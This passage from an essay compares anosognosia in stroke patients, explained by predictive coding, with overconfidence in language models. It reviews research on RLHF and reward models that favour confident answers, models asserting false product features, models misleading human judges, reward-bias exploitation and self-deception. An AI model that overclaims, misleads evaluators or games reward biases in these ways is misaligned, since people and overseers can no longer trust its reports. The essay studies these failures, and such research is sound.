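Fotopoulou's own theory, set out in *Time to get rid of the ‘Modular’ in neuropsychology* (2014), describes this difficulty in mathematical terms. It explains anosognosia through *predictive coding*, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect and corrects its beliefs when the prediction is wrong. How much it corrects them depends on *precision*, which measures how reliable the brain takes a belief or signal to be. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a highly variable signal has low precision.

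In the simplest version of the calculation, the new belief is an average of the old belief and the evidence, weighted by their precisions:

new belief = (old belief × its precision + evidence × its precision) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose that 1 stands for an arm that works normally and 0 for a paralysed one. Decades of experience have given the patient an old belief of 1, with a precision of 4. When she tries to raise the arm and it doesn't move, the evidence is 0. If the signals from the arm are clear, with a precision of 16, her new belief is (1 × 4 + 0 × 16) ÷ 20 = 0.2, and she concludes that the arm is more or less paralysed. If the stroke has reduced the precision of the signals to 1, her new belief is (1 × 4 + 0 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, and she still thinks her arm is nearly fine after the same failure.

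(These numbers only illustrate the idea. No one has measured them in a patient.)

According to Fotopoulou, damage to the insula and basal ganglia makes signals about the state of the body weak and imprecise. These signals also carry feeling, so a patient may see her limp arm without feeling that it is urgent or even personal. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* adds that people normally test their beliefs about a limb by moving it, which a paralysed person can't do. It acknowledges that imprecise sight and sensation are not enough to cause unawareness, since many people with hemiplegia know they are paralysed. It suggests that damage around the insula may also disconnect the plan to move from what moving feels like.

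However, poor signals should only delay the discovery. If each failed movement counts as a separate piece of evidence with a precision of 1, then after 16 failures the belief is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 again. A patient could fail that many times in a morning. To explain why a patient denies her paralysis for a week, the theory needs the further assumption that she doesn't let the failures accumulate, perhaps because she treats each one as a lapse that has little bearing on the next attempt.

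Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, found some evidence for this. They tested 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes, 11 of them anosognosic. Each patient predicted how well they could do an everyday two-handed action, tried it, judged how it went, and predicted again. They did this once with the objects on their left and once with the objects on their right, and rated their confidence each time. None of the patients could perform the actions.

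The researchers used the severity of a patient's neglect and her stated confidence as proxies for precision. Neglect did not seem to affect whether anosognosic patients noticed that an attempt had failed, but it did seem to affect how much the failure changed their next prediction. This fits earlier research in which some patients admitted that the arm hadn't moved but still believed that it worked. The evidence for the theory is indirect, however, because stroke patients can't sit through the hundreds of trials needed to estimate precision properly, and a neglect score measures attention in general.

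### What a motive would add to the sum

This calculation produces denial even though it has no term for a wish. A motive could still change the numbers by leading the patient to give unwelcome evidence less precision than it should have. In the table below, such a motive halves the weight of the evidence, and the old belief always has a precision of 4.

| Precision of the signals from the arm | Belief without the motive | Belief with the motive |
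|---|---|---|
| 16 (clear) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 (impaired) | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1 (very poor) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Suppose a patient says her arm works whenever her belief that it does is above 0.5. The motive doesn't change her answer if her signals are clear, because she acknowledges the paralysis anyway, or if they are very poor, because she would have denied it anyway. It changes her answer only if her signals fall between these extremes. If this is right, studies could correctly find strong effects of motive in some patients and none in others.

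The calculation also shows why a motive is hard to detect. A patient would give the same answers whether her belief of 0.8 came from a damaged signal with a precision of 1 or from a clear signal that she had discounted until it carried as little weight. But better information should help the patient with the damaged signal, while making the truth less frightening should help the one who discounts a clear signal. A motive for discounting should also have no effect on harmless beliefs, so the patients who clung to wrong guesses in a word puzzle are evidence against it.

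Criticism might instead make a patient trust her old, general picture of herself less. If the precision of that picture falls from 4 to 1, even very poor evidence of paralysis is enough to bring her belief down from 0.8 to 0.5. Besharati and colleagues prefer a slightly different version, in which criticism produces negative feelings about the self and undamaged parts of the brain learn from those feelings. Neither version assumes that the patient was hiding something.

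Denial may also have a motive other than the wish to be healthy. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* discusses Ramachandran's view that denial exaggerates a normal defence meant to keep one's beliefs coherent and behaviour stable. The patient would be protecting her sense of being the same person as before the stroke. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, Ramachandran thought that the left hemisphere fits new facts into the existing story until the right hemisphere detects a discrepancy too big to ignore and forces a revision. On this view, a right-hemisphere stroke stops these revisions. But if the "defence" is only a tendency to keep old beliefs, it is difficult to tell apart from an old belief with high precision. Calling it a motive then adds little, unless patients resist changes that threaten their identity more than equally surprising changes that don't.

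### Does hidden knowledge point to a motive?

Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms rely partly on evidence of implicit awareness. Nardone and colleagues found in 2007 that anosognosic patients responded more slowly to words connected with paralysis, as if the words disturbed them. This suggests that the patients register some information about their paralysis and that it affects them emotionally. Like Levy's evidence, the finding doesn't show whether a defence or the brain damage itself keeps them from reporting that information.

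Patients who regain awareness and then lose it again provide better evidence. Turnbull and Salas report that after cold water in the ear had temporarily restored awareness, some patients relapsed and could not recall having acknowledged the paralysis, although they seemed to remember other things. This selective forgetting looks like repression, but it could also arise because people tend to reconstruct the past from what they currently believe. A woman who is certain that her arm works may find a memory of calling it paralysed too implausible to keep. Doctors could test this by getting patients to notice something surprising but harmless on the left side while the water's effect lasts. If patients later forget that as well, distress does not explain the forgetting.

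Some patients are also more accurate when asked about their condition in the third person, as though it were someone else's. This could be because another person's paralysis is less painful to discuss. It could also be because a patient who imagines somebody else with her symptoms can reason from what the doctors have told her, without her lifelong sense of her own arm interfering. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking third-person questions about a harmless fact that the patient gets wrong about herself, since emotional relief could not explain an improvement there.

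Langer and Bogousslavsky note that some anosognosic patients have shown no sign of implicit awareness. They also describe a woman who, after repeated confrontation, told her doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." Asked shortly afterwards whether she believed it, she said no. A defence that keeps a known truth out of speech is the wrong kind of explanation for patients like her, who can say the painful words but seem not to believe them.

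### Gainotti's support for the motivational approach

Gainotti nevertheless concluded in his February 2026 editorial that recent clinical work supports the motivational approach, especially the idea that the system for regulating emotion is damaged. He drew on a collection of new papers. Beccherle and colleagues wrote that clinicians often meet patients who reject the idea of being paralysed, offer implausible excuses and freely admit to minor ailments. Bandiera and colleagues reported that people who regain self-awareness after a severe brain injury may become anxious or depressed. Gainotti also cited Allum's patient, who became aware of his paralysis through videos and then tried to avoid the treatment.

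These observations show that awareness can distress patients, but not that the distress had kept them unaware. Allum's patient would have been better evidence of that if he had gone back to denying his paralysis while seeing the same signs of it.

The word-game result fits poorly with Gainotti's view, and his editorial includes a study of unawareness that he explains without any motive. Luzzi and colleagues examined people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words, objects and people. Those whose disease mainly affected the right temporal lobe were especially unaware of their trouble recognising faces. Gainotti attributes this to the loss of the automatic feeling that a face is familiar. Someone who never gets that feeling has no cue that she has failed to recognise a friend.

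The results of treatment are also hard to explain if unawareness is a defence in most patients. Gainotti cites a systematic review by Kim and colleagues, which found that the more lasting improvements came from treatments in which patients compared what they had meant to do with what they had done, or watched themselves on video. If most patients were shielding themselves from an intolerable truth, they should have resisted more as the proof was repeated, which is why Prigatano and Sherer advise against such tasks for people in denial. A few patients could still react this way without it showing in an average across many, and the man who wanted no more videos may have been one of them.

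## What motive and deficit can mean for a language model

Part of the dispute about patients is whether a patient has an accurate estimate of what she can do, and whether her answer reflects it. This part doesn't depend on distress, which nobody has shown in a language model, so we can ask the same questions about a model and use three numbers to help answer them.

Suppose a user asks a model for the date of a minor treaty.

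- *p* is the true chance that the answer is right. A single date is either right or wrong, so *p* describes a group of similar questions. If the model gets 40 out of 100 such dates right, *p* is 0.4.
- *q* is the model's internal estimate of that chance.
- *r* is the confidence it reports.

The model overclaims by *r* − *p*, which has two parts:

*r* − *p* = (*q* − *p*) + (*r* − *q*)

The difference *q* − *p* is the model's mistake about itself, and *r* − *q* is what it adds in reporting.

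| Case | *p* | *q* | *r* | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge defect | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The estimate is wrong, and the model reports it faithfully |
| Trained disposition to overclaim | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | The estimate is sound, but the report exceeds it |
| Mixture | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 | Each part contributes 0.25 |
| Estimate distorted by training | 0.4 | 0.9 (was 0.4) | 0.9 | Reward has changed the estimate itself |
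| Estimate not used | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The model answers when it should abstain |

A user who sees only *r* can't tell the four overclaiming models apart. There may also be models with no *q*, whose reported confidence is just a learned way of talking, and they too have a self-knowledge defect.

### When training changes the estimate

The contrast between a defect and a disposition is too simple if training can alter *q*. Suppose that *q* was 0.4 after pretraining and that post-training then rewarded confident reports. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in whatever way raises the score, which might mean changing how the model puts *q* into words or raising *q* itself. In the second case, the model ends up with the same numbers as one with a self-knowledge defect, although reward produced them. Identifying reward as the cause would require comparing the model with an earlier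 copy of itself. The second case is the counterpart of self-deception as Mele describes it, in which a bias produces a false belief and no true belief remains underneath.

Some argue that selection could favour such a result. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) draws on the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that self-deception evolved as concealment, since people who believe their own false story are harder to catch. It concludes that an AI built to assert only what it believes could still mislead people if its beliefs about itself were false. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the same incentive in humans and quotes a suggestion that training could give a model a false belief simply because the belief improves its training performance.

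Trivers's reasoning applies only if the audience looks for signs of lying, though. A rater who reads a typed answer can't see physical signs such as blushing, so sincerity may bring a model little extra reward. The pressure would be stronger if developers inspected a model's internal states during training and penalised any mismatch between *q* and *r*, because raising *q* would be one way to avoid the penalty.

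### When the estimate is sound but has no effect

A model may also have a sound estimate, report it honestly and answer anyway. Suppose a wrong date loses 4 points, a right one scores 1 and abstaining scores 0. On average, answering scores better than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A model that answers with *q* = 0.4 scores an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2 points per question. Such a model resembles the four stroke patients who said they were paralysed and then chose tasks that needed two hands.

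Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report behaviour of this kind in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, the small model GPT-5-nano gave an average confidence of about 0.51. It should have answered only when its confidence was above 0.91, but like the other models it almost never abstained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not match a model's true internal estimate. If that estimate, *q*, was really 0.95, the model was right to answer given its estimate, and the error was in its stated confidence.

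### Reward in place of a motive

Suppose two replies to the treaty question give the same wrong year, but one states it flatly and the other adds "but I'm not sure". If the reward model keeps scoring replies like the first one higher, the language model will rarely hedge by the end of training. The training program uses the scores, but the language model doesn't need to represent them, the raters or what the raters like. Similarly, a hoverfly has a wasp's stripes because birds left its more wasp-like ancestors alone, and it doesn't need to know anything about wasps.

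So "the model has a motive to sound sure" could mean any of three things:

- *Selection*: the model sounds sure because training rewarded that.
- *Anticipation*: the model represents what readers are likely to approve of, and its answer depends on this.
- *Deceptive aim*: its answer depends on the fact that the reader will be misled.

Selection is enough for a motivational explanation in a thin sense, since the model overclaims because doing so raised its score. Researchers can establish selection by training copies of a model with different rewards. To establish anticipation, they would also need to show that the model's answer changes when its representation of the reader changes. A deceptive aim requires the most evidence. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers have to show that the answer's misleading effect helps cause the model to prefer it,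 and that the aim is the model's own rather than a product of its instructions.

### The missing premise

People often move quickly from the way developers train models to a claim about what models know:

1. Raters reward confident answers.
2. Training makes rewarded kinds of answer more probable.
3. Therefore the model knows better than it says.

The premises are about *r*, but the conclusion is about *q*. The argument also needs the premise that the model has an accurate internal estimate and that training has left it intact. Without this premise, the same rewards are compatible with a model whose estimate was already too high, a model whose estimate rose along with its reports, and a model that never had an estimate. None of these models has an internal estimate more accurate than its reports, as a model with a low *q* and a high *r* would.

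Even if *q* is lower than *r*, reward may not have caused the gap. Encyclopaedias and textbooks rarely include their writers' doubts, so a model trained only to continue such texts might sound surer than its estimate warrants before any rater has seen its answers.

Questioning a model afterwards doesn't reliably show what it knew when it answered. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial model that gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologised and agreed that it couldn't know the time. It would be a mistake to treat this as an admission of something the model knew all along, because the user had just supplied the fact it admitted. Schilder and Hartmann made the same mistake with Hermine H. when they treated the word "bandage" as a sign of hidden knowledge after using it themselves.

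A more careful experiment by Wu and colleagues has a similar weakness. They gave a model explicit rules and asked whether one entity could contact another. The model's error rate differed depending on whether the path between them was complete or had a link missing, and they took this difference as a sign of a hidden preference or an intention to deceive. They later asked a simpler question to reveal what the model really believed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that the later answer doesn't establish what the model believed when it gave the earlier one. Porcher raised much the same objection to treating what patients say after cold water is put in their ear as evidence of what they knew before. The paper also objects that systematic errors don't establish an aim, since they could come from a tendency to answer yes.

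### Lying, indifference or error

A confident wrong answer is an honest mistake if the model's estimate *q* and its report *r* are both 0.9. If *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.9, the report misstates the estimate, but most people would call it a lie only if the model also aimed to mislead, and selection by reward doesn't give it that aim.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another possibility, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, which he called bullshit. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that language models are indifferent to truth in the same way as the politician. It distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the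 audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't. A system without intentions could produce only the soft kind.

Hicks and his co-authors count a speaker as indifferent to the truth if it merely lacks an attitude to it. Fisher objects that a thing without any attitudes may not be a speaker at all, just as wind in the trees can make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, on which a model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. She adds that models can avoid doing this. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond, but a month later it replied that there was no record of such an incident. To her, it seemed to have begun checking its answers. It might instead have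 learned to answer questions about embarrassing accidents more cautiously, which would not require any checking.

*The Polite Liar* attributes overconfidence in language models to RLHF. DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent and confident answers, so the reward favours an impression of reliability over accuracy. According to DeVilling, this makes the model "structurally indifferent" to truth, without any intention to deceive, despite the paper's title. DeVilling also says that truth has no influence on the reward in such a system. That is too strong, because raters catch some mistakes and mark them down, and software checks some answers in other parts of post-training.

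The essay is also unclear about *q*. It denies that models have beliefs, but one of its examples is a model that is 60 per cent confident about when the steam engine was invented and states the answer without qualification. If the 60 per cent is accurate, the model has assessed its answer and the fault lies in how it reports the assessment. That is a disposition to overclaim, which wouldn't be bullshit on Fisher's definition. DeVilling's proposed measure also fails to distinguish this disposition from a self-knowledge defect, because it leaves out *q*. It divides the confidence of the wording by the strength of the evidence, and a good score is about 1. If *p* stands for the evidence, a model with a self-knowledge defect and one that overclaims both score 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25.

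Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, do include *q*. They disagree with Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent and say that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues argue that a model can be treated as having an "effective belief", based on how it represents the facts, and an "effective intent", based on which outcomes it prioritises. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the model's internal belief in a statement and whether it asserts it. The index is near 0 if assertions follow beliefs, even false ones, and near 1 if the two are unrelated.

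Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants. When the product information showed that a cheap item lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed 11.8 per cent of the time that the item had it. After RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, it did so 67.9 per cent of the time. The index rose by about 0.29, and they conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

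This is better evidence for a trained disposition than any argument about what raters like, because the fact was in the model's prompt. But a higher index need not mean indifference, since it can also rise when a model becomes less cautious about what it asserts. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If it asserts those above 0.5, the index is 0.05. If training lowers the threshold to 0.2, it asserts three of them and the index rises to 0.27, although its beliefs still determine exactly what it asserts. The index also measures belief indirectly, using the probabilities the model gives to the options in a separate multiple-choice question.

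Scientific American published the opposite view, that a model cannot know when it is wrong because it can't represent truth or form beliefs. On this view, *q* doesn't exist. But *q* only has to be an internal quantity that tracks the chance of being right and can affect the answer. Researchers can look for such a quantity without deciding what a belief is or whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense, which experiments may be unable to settle.

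### Clinical words for models

*AI Deception* (2023) suggests that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in language models. It relies on experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt biased a model's answer, while its written reasoning gave a false impression of what had driven the answer. The paper compares the model to people who use motivated reasoning to shield themselves from unpleasant truths. But the model had no evident reason to avoid the truth about an irrelevant feature of its prompt. Its explanations look more like the confabulations of split-brain patients.

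In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents and divided each document among five copies of a model, which reviewed their parts separately. The combined reports missed most of the contradictions. In one run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 noted privately that a contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", yet the final report flagged none of the contract's four contradictions. Fukui concludes that the system had registered the problem and given it no weight. He considered calling this anosognosia but chose anosodiaphoria, Babinski's word for indifference to a known deficit. He uses the term as an analogy for behaviour and doesn't claim that a model has feelings.

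The analogy is loose because the defect was in the contract, whereas an anosodiaphoric patient is unconcerned about a defect in her own body. Noticing that a contract favours one side is also different from noticing that two of its clauses contradict each other. Fukui could not say how common the pattern was, because the automated judge he tried was right in at most half of the cases it flagged.

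Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, apply the term to a defect in the model itself. They used quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with less precision to save memory, and asked models whether they were quantized. The models couldn't answer reliably, even when shown their own earlier answers. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal states could distinguish 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards.

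Clinicians would not call this implicit awareness, because the information didn't guide anything the models did. The classifier had also learned from examples of all three versions, whereas a quantized model has no record of its unquantized state for comparison. Most of the damage was also invisible from outside, unlike the paralysis a patient denies, which everyone else in the room can see. A classifier given only the text identified the version just under 40 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33.

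Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on to report the precision from the model's internal states. It became perfectly accurate on the quantization method used in training but failed on others, so it had learned to recognise traces of that method rather than a loss of precision in general. They think patients have damaged monitoring circuits, while models probably never developed any. If so, this kind of unawareness is a self-knowledge defect with no *q*, and rewarding a model for candour would not help until training had also given it something to report.

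## How raters and reward models treat confident answers

Many people share DeVilling's view that RLHF teaches models to sound sure, but DeVilling offers no new data on what raters prefer.

That explanation holds only if raters prefer confident answers, a reward model learns this preference from them, and training on the reward model's scores changes how sure the language model sounds. Researchers have examined all three steps, and the evidence is weakest for the raters' preference.

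### What raters choose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at raters' choices in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Each dataset consists of pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. They searched the texts for emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain", and for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72 per cent of the texts raters chose and 2.95 per cent of those they rejected. They should have been more common in the chosen texts if raters liked confidence, but they were slightly less common. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones and 9 per cent less often than plain ones.

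Raters gave no bonus for emphasis but chose hedged answers less often, so the common claim that they simply like confidence is wrong. The claim could still be defended on the grounds that a plain answer already sounds confident, and another part of the study supports this. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged openings only about 10 per cent of the time. A rater who prefers "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is therefore choosing the answer that most people would treat as certain.

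It is less clear that raters dislike the hedge itself. The evidence from the datasets is a correlation, since nobody gave those raters the same answer with and without a hedge, and the hedged answers may simply have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, 53 per cent of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32 per cent of the hedged ones. Imagine a rater who ignores the wording, picks whichever answer is right, and tosses a coin if both are right or both are wrong. Given one emphatic and one hedged answer of this quality, she would pick the emphatic one about 60 per cent of the time. That is a bigger gap than the one in the datasets, so a dislike of mistakes could in principle explain all of it. (The datasets also include summaries and conversations, where this calculation may not apply.)

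*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did vary the wording and found no such bias in people. It added hedges and emphatic phrases to answers without changing their content, and human judges went by whether the content was correct. Both findings may be right, because the judges in this experiment had to identify correct answers, while raters in RLHF pick the answer they think is better. Those raters may find a hedged answer less helpful even when it is correct.

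A rater who never learns whether an answer was right also has little reason to value a hedge. In other experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They saw how they had done after each round. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players learned within about 20 rounds to rely on almost every emphatic answer and almost no hedged ones. Raters who got such feedback might start to reward hedging, but the players did not rate any answers.

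Other players met a Marvin that gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision 76 per cent of the time in those rounds and only 86 per cent in the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was by then completely reliable. Players whose Marvin had instead hedged five right answers recovered to 98 per cent. So people misled by overconfidence were slower to learn when they could trust the system. The groups were small, with 25 players each before the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants.

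### How reward models score the same answer

The effect of wording is easier to isolate in a reward model, because a researcher can give it the same answer phrased in different ways. Zhou and colleagues tested the public reward model whose training data they had examined. They paired questions about capital cities with different openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

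The scores follow the same order as the raters' choices, but the gaps are much larger. If the scores work in the usual way, a lead of 5.89 points means a predicted chance of more than 99 per cent that a rater would choose the plain statement over the hedged one, whereas the raters' real choices were close to even. A reward model may greatly exaggerate a slight tendency in its data. Part of the difference could also come from the test, because a hedge takes up much more of a one-line answer about a capital than of a long summary.

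Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models treat numerical confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models, in which one answer is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They drew the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

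When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence number, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher number. This preference is reasonable for good answers, but the models also showed it for bad ones. When the researchers gave the better answer a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before. The preference was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction about the confidence scale.

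Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so the models can't have learned to favor high scores from raters' judgments of them. They must have extended something else they had learned, perhaps the association between hedging and rejected answers. These results also fit Zhou's, since a high confidence score beat a low one, as emphasis beat hedging. But Leng and colleagues did not test whether "Confidence: 9" beats giving no score.

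More recent reward models still have the bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. Every reward model tested in the paper scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones by an average of 22.6 per cent.

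The same paper reports reducing the bias by adjusting the reward models' internal states, using the average difference between their states for hedged and unhedged answers. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, and that a general bias against hedging had been masking it.

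*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when one bias in a reward model is corrected, training pushes the language model towards the reward model's other biases. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more flattering, and one trained to exploit a bias towards flattery also wrote longer answers. If something similar happens with confidence, a language model that is no longer rewarded for sounding sure might write longer answers instead. Longer answers are sometimes better, though, since they often contain more information.

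Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, because they cost less than people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, and found that hedges counted against an answer more than emphatic phrases did. In a test where judges were given the correct answer for comparison, the small model Llama-3-8B accepted 95 per cent of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 48 per cent with them. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell from 95 to 92 per cent. Bigger judges were generally less sensitive to wording, so this problem may shrink as models improve. But in another test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers made judges switch their preference to a weaker model's in over 30 per cent of cases.

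AI judges can be too generous as well as too harsh. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is mainly about grading that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, but it also cites evidence that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers to maths problems as correct.

### From the reward to the language model

A biased reward model matters only if training on its scores makes the language model more confident. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of development. The versions without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and those with RLHF did the opposite. This result is compatible with the reward model's preference for plain statements, because many of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty, and a model that has to choose between emphasis and a hedge would score higher with emphasis.

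This comparison also shows only a correlation, because the companies may have changed other things between versions. The later versions of LLaMA-2, for example, had been through both RLHF and an earlier stage in which they learned to imitate good answers.

Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of smaller public models before and after training on human preferences, asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before this training and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards. To find out whether the reward model was responsible, they then ran their own training with PPO, a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

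| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 0.58 |
| PPO with questions about confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 0.51 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 0.56 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 0.58 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

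The first two rows don't fit the simple claim that RLHF ruins calibration. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B it reduced calibration error in 9 of the 12 comparisons they report. One reason is that the model became more accurate on most of these tests. When a model already reports near-maximum confidence, getting more answers right brings its accuracy closer to its confidence.

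The model was also very overconfident before RLHF. On school maths problems that it had to answer without showing its working, it was right 12 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 86 points, so its average confidence must have been around 98 per cent. Human preferences can't have caused that overconfidence unless they had already influenced the examples the model learned to imitate.

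The third and fourth rows of the table give the clearest evidence that the reward matters. In both cases, a quarter of the simple prompts in training asked the model for its confidence, and only the reward model differed. With the ordinary reward model, accuracy and calibration error add up to 99.7 per cent, which suggests that the language model rated its confidence 10 out of 10 nearly every time. On the maths problems they add up to exactly 100, although the model got only about one in ten right. With the corrected reward model, the error was lower on all six tests of this kind. This experiment shows that a reward model's treatment of confidence can change the confidence a language model reports. However, Leng and colleagues give a single figure for each method on each test, so it's hard to tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

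PPO-M corrects the reward model by training it further on pairs of answers, with the better and the worse answer each shown at both high and low confidence. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The researchers then use it in ordinary RLHF.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the answer before scoring it, and then adjusts the score:

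adjusted reward = average + 2 × confidence × (score − average)

Here "average" is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The formula is rearranged from the one Leng and colleagues give and uses the setting from their main experiments. Confidence works like the size of a bet. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 at 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9, but 0.8 at 0.1.

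The formula favours extreme statements of confidence. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, a model maximises its reward by stating full confidence, and if the expected score is slightly below average, by stating none. Reporting 70 per cent confidence therefore has no advantage, even when it is accurate. The reward also depends on the reward model's score for the answer, which may be wrong. In practice, training didn't produce these extremes, and calibration improved a great deal.

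Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C made the model noticeably better at identifying which of its answers to these questions were wrong. The last column of the table is no higher after either method than before RLHF. The methods mostly lowered confidence overall, which doesn't require better information about any particular answer. Performance on a test of general conversation changed little, with PPO-M scoring 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO.

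A related method did improve this ability. Leng and colleagues adapted PPO-M to DPO, which trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On maths problems where the model showed its working, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Training on the same pairs without confidence scores raised it only to 0.60. The extra training may have led the model to report information it already had about its mistakes, or it may have given the model that information.

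All of these methods change how the reward treats stated confidence. Others, such as the one in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), instead deduct points for wrong answers. None of the experiments above changed the raters' choices and then traced the effect through a reward model to a language model. Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this by swapping the labels on some pairs so that the hedged text counts as the chosen one.

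### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model can also persuade people of something false without stating any confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

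For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from user votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

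The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 items per task, using model output from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program. Correct judgements earned them more money.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
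|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

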